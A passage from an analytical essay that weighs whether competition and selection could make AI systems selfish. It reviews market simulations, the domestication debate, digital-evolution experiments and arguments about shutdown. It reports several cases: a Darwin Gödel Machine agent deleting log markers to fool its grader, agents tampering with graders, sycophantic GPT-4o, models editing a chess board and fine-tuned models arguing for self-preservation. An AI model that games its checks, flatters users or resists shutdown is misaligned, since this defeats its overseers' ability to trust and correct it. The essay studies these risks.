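Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested the effect of a payment rule when nobody picks the winners by hand. They gave twenty agents the same arithmetic problem, with five-digit numbers, in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes had no penalty, but each token of output cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced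 it with a new one, whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know about the payments or how they had done, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

Over ten runs of the market that fined mistakes, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market that charged for tokens, output fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Writing out the steps of a calculation uses tokens but makes the answer more likely to be right, so selection for brevity also reduced accuracy. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. The average agent was still losing about 60 units per round at the end, so the pressure to write less continued.

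In a comparison condition, the researchers removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant. Rewording the prompts therefore doesn't explain the collapse in the token market.

The experiment supports one part of Hendrycks's case, that competition can spread a bad trait that nobody wanted and no agent intended. But the trait was carelessness, and it didn't help any agent escape control. The market also paid full price for wrong answers, which is unusual. Real customers would soon abandon an arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result applies best to qualities that buyers find hard to check.

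Competition can select against honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to remain truthful.

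Competition did reward deception here, at least with simulated audiences, but the lies served the seller, candidate or influencer rather than the model. A firm that kept the most persuasive model would be spreading a deceptive one, though that model could still obey the firm perfectly.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich consider this difference between serving an owner and serving oneself decisive, because people control which AI systems get built, approved and released. OpenAI's staff decided to develop GPT-5; it didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies. Since developers try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, those traits should lower a system's fitness. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that are even slightly better at serving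 people to multiply and take over.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between firms doesn't by itself select for selfish AI, because customers can want safety. Flying became much safer while airlines fought for market share. Passengers cared about crashes, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglected security could lose a lot of money. Legal settlements over the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich give nuclear power as a similar example. Early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of electricity.

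They attribute the difference in these industries to consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability. It isn't clear how far those conditions apply to AI. A plane crash is public, the victims are often customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. When an AI system misleads people, its users may be pleased with it, and the harm may fall on strangers or come to light years later.

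Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences between AI and technologies such as reactors and aircraft. AI can go wrong in far more ways than a reactor can, so regulators will struggle to list the dangers in advance. They reply that the wide use of AI also exposes it to many kinds of testing and many safety requirements, none of which favours an instinct for dominance. Engineers also don't understand the inner workings of a large neural network as well as they understand those of an aircraft. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but people still did the selecting.

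### Who selects when everyone can copy

Müller and his co-authors replied that this picture assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. A company may select for docility, but, as Boudry quotes them, downstream platforms may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and criminals for skill at attacking others.

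Boudry accepts that this happens, but he counts all these people as breeders, criminals included. In his view, the harm from a model bred for fraud comes from its breeder's intentions, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies that design them to be addictive. He also thinks AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type when its selectors vary. Similarly, people have bred dogs in many directions because they wanted different things from them.

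That argument works for traits that selectors disagree about, but it is weaker for traits that suit most of them, which may include Hendrycks's examples of seeming useful and being hard to remove. Independent developers can also push models in the same direction without meaning to, as the drift towards permissive licences on Hugging Face showed. Where one bad lineage could do great damage, the risk remains even if the others are harmless.

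Criminal breeding also makes it harder to separate domesticated from feral AI. A criminal would value software that hides from administrators, moves to new machines and survives attempts to delete it. These traits serve him while he controls the software, but the software would also need them to persist after he lost control. Systems from a breeder scenario could therefore start an ecosystem scenario.

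### Whether breeding for intelligence weakens control

In the same exchange, Müller and his co-authors argue that farm animals are a misleading comparison for AI. Breeders selected for fur colour or milk taste, which don't make animals harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets humans control other animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing the PNAS paper, says that selecting for higher benchmark scores may erode control and weaken alignment.

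The contrast with animals is overdrawn, since people have also bred dogs for obedience, a trait directly relevant to control. Boudry's main answer, however, is that programmers have been making chess programs stronger for decades, and the programs are no harder to control than before, even though they now play far better than the best grandmasters. Boudry thinks a desire for dominance must come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

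Chess programs show that a system can be skilled without seeking power. But a chess program can only choose moves, so a stronger one has no more influence over its owner than a weak one. General-purpose agents can run commands and edit files. Brennan and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models played against a chess engine and sometimes edited the board when they couldn't win normally. The models weren't seeking dominance, but their wider abilities let them win in a way their instructions didn't cover. Selection for intelligence can therefore make AI systems harder to control even if they have no wish to escape control.

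Müller and colleagues add in their reply that usefulness trades off against controllability. An agent that asks permission before every action is easy to supervise but tiresome to use. If customers choose agents that ask less often, they select for autonomy, though they may think of it only as convenience.

### What testers can't see

Even the strictest developers can select only on behaviour they observe, which is why Müller and colleagues worry about rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. Ten thousand test conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If the public then held 100 million conversations a day with the model, it would fail about 100 times a day. Testing also wouldn't favour a variant without the fault, since both versions would almost always pass.

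Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, and he grants that it carries some risk. But the comparison understates the risk for AI, because a dog with a hidden fault can bite only the people it meets, while millions of people may be using copies of a faulty model at once, all with the same fault.

An AI system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this possibility but consider the argument circular. A system that hides selfish aims to survive selection must already have those aims, so selection can't have produced them. They add that gradual selection for deceit would require developers to miss it generation after generation.

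The objection applies to deliberate concealment but not to a tendency that happens to improve a system's scores. In Harris's model, deception spreads whenever it increases fitness, even if no program starts with a selfish aim. Flattery could spread this way among models that users rate.

Boudry notes that developers push back against apparent deception by retraining their models. He also cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that firms are racing towards better alignment, and whose evidence is that successive models score better on alignment tests. However, rising scores don't show whether models are becoming better behaved or only better at the tests.

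In a 2026 capability evaluation, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks. According to the independent investigation that Brennan and colleagues describe, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The investigators also recorded refusals, restraint and help that brought the helper no benefit. These observations suggest that a score on such a test would be a poor basis for choosing which agents to copy, though they don't establish that selection produced the behaviour.

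### Military selection

Consumer demand and liability helped make flying safer, but they do much less to restrain weapon designers, because the people a weapon harms aren't the ones buying it. Armies still have strong reasons to want obedience, since a weapon that ignores orders endangers the side using it. Military buyers are therefore likely to favour weapons that are lethal but obedient, which would be domesticated rather than selfish.

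Hendrycks's argument fits armies best where it concerns delegating decisions to AI. If a force that waits for a human to approve each action loses to one that doesn't, both sides will have reason to stop requiring that approval. Each side could lose control of its weapons this way even though it still wants them to obey.

Military competition would produce selfish weapons more directly if it no longer rewarded obedience. Boudry and Friederich discuss Domingos's example of a military that tries to breed the ultimate soldier by walling off ten thousand square miles of land, setting millions of robots to fight for control of a factory, and letting the winners reproduce. They agree that such a tournament, run over many generations, would probably produce systems that seek dominance and aggressively resist shutdown, and they can't rule out that a rogue actor might set one up. Armed forces publish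 little about which AI systems they keep and which they discard, so the claim that ordinary military competition has a similar effect rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

### Four decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Commercial developers have made some of their choices in public. In the four cases below, people did all the selecting, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but they didn't always select for safety.

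In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. After public complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its release.

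Users first selected for agreeable answers through their ratings, at the expense of safety, and OpenAI then selected against flattery under public pressure. The episode fits Harris's warning about human judgement as a measure of fitness. It also shows how much control a company has when a model runs on its own servers. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. This time customers did the selecting, and they favored a personality they liked. To some degree they favored it over safety, because OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as the less sycophantic model.

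The restoration of GPT-4o is awkward for Boudry's argument that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend at all on how successfully it deceives anyone. Warmth isn't deception, but GPT-4o's manner with its users did affect how long it stayed in service. GPT-4o was a mild version of the system Hendrycks describes, one that people are reluctant to switch off, and it didn't need a plan to become one. OpenAI eventually retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

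The same month, Anthropic changed its company rules. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's management made the selection, favoring freedom to keep pace with rivals over a safety constraint. It did so for the reason Hendrycks gives, since the constraint seemed too great a disadvantage when others didn't share it. The change doesn't show that Claude, Anthropic's model, became more selfish, but it does make it less certain that the company would stop development if a future version did.

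In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI selected against a model that overstepped, putting safety ahead of a planned release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

Of the four cases, this is the hardest for Hendrycks to explain, because he expects competition to weaken respect for limits. Holding the model back may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, since it still had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing earlier that month. A company withholding a model while a rival was taking its customers would be stronger evidence for domestication. The fault was also common enough for internal tests to find, and a model that overstepped only once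 in a million tasks would probably have passed.

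## What evolving computer programs have done

Researchers have let computer programs evolve for more than thirty years, so there is direct evidence of how selection affects software. In some experiments, the programs copied themselves without anyone scoring them, which makes these experiments miniature ecosystem scenarios. In others, a researcher decided what counted as success, as a breeder would.

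### Programs that nobody scored

In most early simulations of evolution, the software scored each individual and copied the highest scorers. Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), had no scoring. Its programs had to copy themselves, and those that succeeded became more common.

Tierra is a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions, each a basic step such as adding one to a number or jumping to another part of the program. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own simulated processor, and both programs go on copying.

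The programs take turns running for a short slice of processor time each. Once about 375 of them have filled most of the memory, a part of the system called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move up the queue. A program that copies itself in fewer steps can therefore leave more descendants before the reaper deletes it. The system introduces variation by occasionally flipping a bit in memory or making a mistake in copying.

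No program in Tierra can write over another's memory, but any program can read and run another's instructions, and parasites evolved that exploit this. The ancestor marks parts of its code with short patterns. If one particular bit flips, the pattern that marks the copying routine becomes identical to the one that marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring have no copying routine. The offspring search nearby memory for the routine, and if a complete program is close enough, they use its routine to copy themselves.

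Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Programs of 79 instructions evolved that resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live off them. In some programs, when a parasite ran the copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the program's own location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied that program instead. These hyper-parasites drove the ordinary parasites extinct. Some of their descendants could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and 27-instruction cheats evolved that sat between such neighbours and took control of their processors.

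Ordinary parasites didn't wipe out their hosts. As hosts became scarce, most parasites couldn't find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. In one experiment, Ray switched off mutation and ran 20 sizes of self-sufficient program together. Only eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite.

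These cycles support Boudry's point that parasites seldom eliminate the organisms they depend on. But Ray also set self-sufficient programs against each other in pairs, and a less efficient program could die out. One program, 89 instructions long, needed about 40 per cent more steps than normal to copy itself and went extinct before the system had executed a million instructions. An AI system that could persist without people would be more like these self-sufficient competitors than like a parasite.

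Ray wrote the ancestor by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-replicating programs would arise without a handwritten ancestor. They began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In the simple language they used, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers along the string, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code.

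In each round, or epoch, the computer picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair end to end and runs the result as one program. Code and data share the same string, so running it can overwrite either half. The computer then cuts the string in two and returns both halves to the population. A replicator is a program that copies itself over the program it is joined to.

To detect a takeover, the researchers used a measure they call high-order entropy:

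H − C/n

Here H is the Shannon entropy per byte, which is high when many byte values are about equally common. C is the size of the whole population after compression, in bits, and n is the number of bytes. Random text scores close to zero because it hardly compresses. A population of copies of one program scores higher because it compresses to almost nothing, although its bytes are still varied.

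Replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, although nothing in the system rewarded copying. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Only 3 out of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 epochs, so replicators were rarely present from the start. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

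*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the same researchers, revises this conclusion. It describes a detector that runs a program repeatedly with random partners and checks whether its copies still work, so it can spot a replicator before it spreads. The original method tested about 5 million programs, on average, before the first replicator appeared. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but drawing them from a mixture in which half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, though replicators need it to spread.

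The programming language also matters. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes. No replicator arose by itself in billions of executions, even in a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator. Yet when the researchers inserted a replicator by hand, its copies often took over quickly. This result matters more for AI, because people could build the first replicator instead of waiting for one to arise by chance.

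### Programs that people scored

Avida, a later system than Tierra, combines the two approaches. Like Tierra, it starts with a hand-written ancestor, and its programs copy themselves, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. But Avida gives more running time to programs that perform extra computations, so researchers can reward particular tasks.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop digital organisms from getting better at replicating so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. The system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

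Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement. He then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any running organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

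Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already have selfish aims before it can hide them from selection. Ofria's organisms had no aims to hide, yet they evolved to evade his test. The test deleted fast replicators that revealed their speed and spared those that happened not to, so it selected for evasion. His eventual remedy relied on monitoring the organisms in the environment where they normally lived. A developer who approves a model based on laboratory tests alone is using a method closer to Ofria's original test than to this remedy.

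Ofria's story is one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions. Some describe solutions that were better than researchers had expected, or that resembled ones found in nature. In many others, a researcher wrote a fitness function, which is a formula for scoring candidates, and the evolved candidates scored highly without doing what the researcher wanted. When the computer artist Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, they evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. In another project, programs controlled the brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. Some applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and came out as zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

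GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, exploited several tests in this way. In one case, it had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, that program and all its competitors then received perfect scores.

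Sims's falling creatures exploited a badly chosen measure, whereas the GenProg program deleted files used to measure its performance. It could do this only because it had access to those files, and an AI agent working on real computers may have much wider access.

Lehman and colleagues call their collection a "greatest hits", so it can't be used to estimate how often evolved solutions exploit loopholes. They think the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. In many of these cases, the researchers noticed the odd result, closed the loophole and then got something closer to what they wanted. They could often see that something was wrong by watching the creature or reading the program, which is harder when the product is a large neural network.

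### Agents that rewrite their own code

Now that language models can write code, they offer an alternative to random mutation for varying a program. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to produce new versions of an AI agent. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

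The system begins with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one as a parent, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reviews records of its performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, so even one that scores poorly can have strong descendants.

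The language model's weights stay fixed while the program around it evolves. The program gained better editing tools, for example, and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on a subset of SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5 per cent of problems, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent.

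Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two variants to see which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding couldn't help with later changes. The other had no archive and always built on the latest working version. Both did worse than the full system. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only its best performer would have discarded them.

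In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to correct a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running anything. The agent's code added special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. The scoring program, which gave scores from 0 to 2, detected imitated tool use by checking for these markers in the model's own text.

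One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing invented tool use from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the scoring program found nothing to penalise even though the problem was unsolved. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents. They report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

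Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who include the Darwin Gödel Machine among the techniques "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. They emphasise that its open-ended exploration improves its ability to write code as well as its scores. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. None of the agents reproduces on its own in the wild.

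Boudry is right about the machine as Zhang and colleagues built it. Its agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and they run in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what they can affect. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents from their main experiments. Still, choosing the criterion doesn't guarantee control over selection. People decided what the score should measure, but the agent that removed the markers altered the evidence on which the score depended.

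The control that researchers plan to give AI systems next offers stronger support for the argument by Müller and his co-authors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could edit the exploration process, including how it divides up computing power, and that the tasks could evolve along with the agents. Either change would give the system part of the breeder's job. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents already lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them. That gives them more influence over variation, but the breeder would keep its role until they also controlled the criterion for success or the copying.

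*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution with a different measure, the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent together with its descendants. In Harris's model, too, a program's long-run success depends on its descendants. But people still define the Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure, so this is still breeding, though of a more far-sighted kind.

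### Language models in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used opponents that became harder to beat, rather than a fixed benchmark, whose problems stay the same however good the agents become. The title refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name to describe species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

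Kumar and colleagues had language models write programs for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to be the last one running by making its opponents crash. Instructions and data occupy the same memory, so warriors can overwrite each other and modify themselves. The researchers evolved new warriors in rounds, training each against all the earlier ones. People set the aim of the game, but what a warrior had to do to succeed depended on the growing collection of past winners.

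In 1991 Ray thought that Core War programs could copy themselves but, fortunately, not evolve. He considered ordinary machine code too brittle, since almost any random change breaks the program. Tierra has only 32 instructions, while Redcode, the language of Core War, has about 100 billion, counting every combination of instruction and number as different, as Ray did. A language model avoids much of this difficulty because it has learned from human code and can propose sensible changes. Ray's argument held for random mutation, but it is much weaker when a language model revises the programs.

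Separate runs of *Digital Red Queen* produced warriors that behaved more and more alike as they became robust against a wide range of opponents. Similar pressures can therefore lead to similar results from different starting points. Every run used the same game, so this finding is compatible with Boudry's view that breeders with different tastes would produce different kinds of AI.

### Small programs, closed worlds and the limits of novelty

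The programs in Tierra evolved quickly because they were tiny. Ray's larger computers ran about a million Tierran instructions a minute, and the ancestor needed 813 to copy itself. That is enough for roughly 1,200 births a minute, which would replace the whole population more than three times. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, or one every four hours, because a language model had to write each agent and then attempt the test problems. Agents that spread without such tests could reproduce faster.

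These experiments do not contradict Boudry's view that blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a desire for dominance. But evading a test is much easier, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did it in two modifications. In Tierra, a single flipped bit was enough to make a parasite.

Selection without a score also didn't make programs more intelligent in general. In Tierra it often made them shorter. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. But this depended on how Ray divided processor time. Equal slices favoured small programs, and when he gave large programs more than their share, they grew, in one run to over 23,000 instructions. A designer who never scores a program can still influence what evolves through how they divide resources. If AI systems spread without human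 control and had to find their own computing power, selection might likewise favour simple versions that need little of it over the most capable ones.

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of things. Ray hoped to start something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. In his longest runs, programs received processor time in proportion to their size. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions, then programs of 400 to 800 instructions suddenly replaced them. The mix of sizes continued to change, but Ray saw no lasting move beyond that range. Two populations whose programs grew even larger died out, probably because longer programs collected too many copying errors to produce working offspring.

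Ray defined a living system as one that replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* concludes that Tierra's creatures don't meet his definition. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw new replicators displace old ones, for example when programs on a simulated Z80 microprocessor evolved to use its instructions for copying whole blocks of memory. They leave open how much complexity such systems can eventually produce. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving in a longer run, and note that the unchanging language model limits what its agents can do.

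The worlds were also closed, partly for safety. Ray worried that programs evolving in a real computer's machine code could turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate. Inside a simulated computer, they were no more dangerous than text in a file. The simulation also left them little to exploit except each other and a few fixed rules for memory and processor time. AI agents on the internet have access to software, money and people, all of which keep changing. Tierra's plateau is therefore weak evidence that evolution among such agents would stall, although no experiment has yet shown that a richer environment would keep it going.

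## Whether AI systems act to keep themselves running

Programs can evolve to evade deletion without representing the threat internally. Public fears about AI usually involve a system that recognises that people are about to switch it off and deliberately acts to stop them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI has no reason to behave this way, because it never needed to evolve a survival instinct.

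Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. In animals it comes from natural selection, which built the drive to survive and breed into even the simplest nervous systems. AI didn't go through that process, so they argue that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. They add that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates.

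The elephants are better evidence about dominance than about survival, since elephants of both sexes try to stay alive. The argument also rules out only evolution as a cause of self-preservation. If something else can cause it, an AI system could still resist shutdown.

In an essay on Boudry and Friederich's critique of Hendrycks, Boudry observes that cattle and pigs still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of breeding for docility. They inherited the instinct for self-preservation from wild ancestors, and breeders have never removed it. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but developers train language models on enormous amounts of writing by humans, who are products of natural selection.

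### Other sources of self-preservation

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed instrumental convergence into a general argument that an AI system could try to preserve itself without any survival instinct, because self-preservation helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, in this argument, avoiding shutdown is a special case of self-preservation.

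The reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose an agent values the outcome at U if it keeps running and at P if someone shuts it down. If it does nothing, the chance of shutdown is g. By interfering, it can lower the chance to f. Interfering then raises the expected value of the outcome by

(g − f)(U − P)

This is positive whenever U is greater than P. An agent that aims only to file invoices will file more if it stays on, so it has a reason to interfere with shutdown even though it doesn't value its own existence. As Thorstad explains, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version, in which an agent that prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown will reliably act to prevent shutdown.

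Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the off switch to get them. If the agent also places a value c on not tampering, it will tamper only when (g − f)(U − P) is greater than c. For example, if tampering cuts the chance of shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent and staying on is worth 10 units, the gain is 4 units, so the agent will not tamper if c is above 4. Thorstad gives a similar example of his dog, which will eat something disgusting off the ground if left alone but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working and still stop on request.

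AI systems could also learn to keep themselves running by imitating people. A language model learns to produce text like the text it was trained on, and people in stories, letters and news reports usually try to stay alive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a direct test of whether text can teach models to do the same. The researchers fine-tuned models on replies that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one reply, the model answers "Are you alive?" by saying that it isn't biologically alive, and that replacing it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.

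The researchers then tested the models in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model acted as the other party for up to eight turns, and a separate judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. Training on replies rewritten to include such reasons had the strongest effect. In a conversation that scored 8, the model clearly argued for its own continuation but didn't refuse or deceive. Text alone can therefore teach a model to argue this way, but these examples were written for that purpose, so the experiment doesn't show to what extent ordinary training text has the same effect.

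Training can also reward models for finishing tasks. For example, a developer might give a model thousands of programming problems and reinforce whatever led to a solution. If some attempts hit obstacles, such as a missing file or a command that stops the program, the model earns more reward by working around them. It may then work around a shutdown command out of the same habit, even if it does no reasoning about survival.

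These explanations imply different behavior. An agent that reasons from its goals should accept shutdown when shutdown serves those goals. A model that imitates should behave differently depending on the kind of story it seems to be in, and one with a habit of finishing tasks should stop resisting once the task is done.

### Boudry's case against instrumental convergence

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress, Boudry says he thinks the argument from instrumental convergence depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". He writes that an animal's goals persist from one situation to the next and serve its survival, because evolution shaped them that way, while a chess program's goal applies to one game, or even one move. No chess program resists being unplugged when it is about to deliver checkmate, even though it can't win once it is off.

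Boudry recommends that developers give AI systems goals with conditions and time limits, such as doing a job only while running and always subject to further instructions. Developers could also set a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown, which would make c very large in the formula above. Boudry also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that many AI products are now loose collections of models. Boudry reports that one such system might start dozens of models on demand for brief tasks, leaving no lasting, unified entity whose survival could be at stake.

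Thorstad is also sceptical, for a different reason. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and some of them may conflict with self-preservation. Survival could help with one goal and still be the wrong choice overall. The argument for self-preservation is weaker still in the cases that matter most, where the agent's continued operation would lead to a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also frustrate many of the goals an agent might have. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

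Developers can't simply write a goal into a neural network, which is the weak point in Boudry's proposal. A later note in TurnTrout's *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* warns against treating reward as a description of what a system wants. In training, reward strengthens or weakens whatever processes inside the network produced the behaviour. A penalty for resisting shutdown will make resistance rarer in situations like those in training, but it doesn't give the model a rule that applies in all other situations. The same warning counts against instrumental convergence, since some formal arguments for it treat the reward function as the agent's goal.

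Defenders of the argument don't have to assume that AI systems have animal goals. Asked in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. A reader commenting on one of Boudry's essays wrote that chatbots had no goals but that agents now pursue them for short periods, such as an hour, and estimated that the length of these periods doubles about every seven months.

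This reply seems right but incomplete. An agent halfway through a week's work has a reason to keep running that a chess program doesn't, at least until the work is finished. But the agent might still obey an instruction to stop, and general arguments about goals can't settle whether it would.

### Language models in a world with food and death

Researchers have tried to find out whether AI systems act to keep themselves running by having language models control simulated agents that can die. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Their version has 30 by 30 squares and contains no real or simulated people. At every step, a language model receives a description of each agent's surroundings and chooses that agent's action.

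An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. It gains 50 by stepping onto a food source and uses 150 to reproduce. It can also give energy to nearby agents, or kill them and take theirs. It dies when its energy runs out. It can see a 5 by 5 area around itself, exchange messages over a slightly larger area and remember its last three steps.

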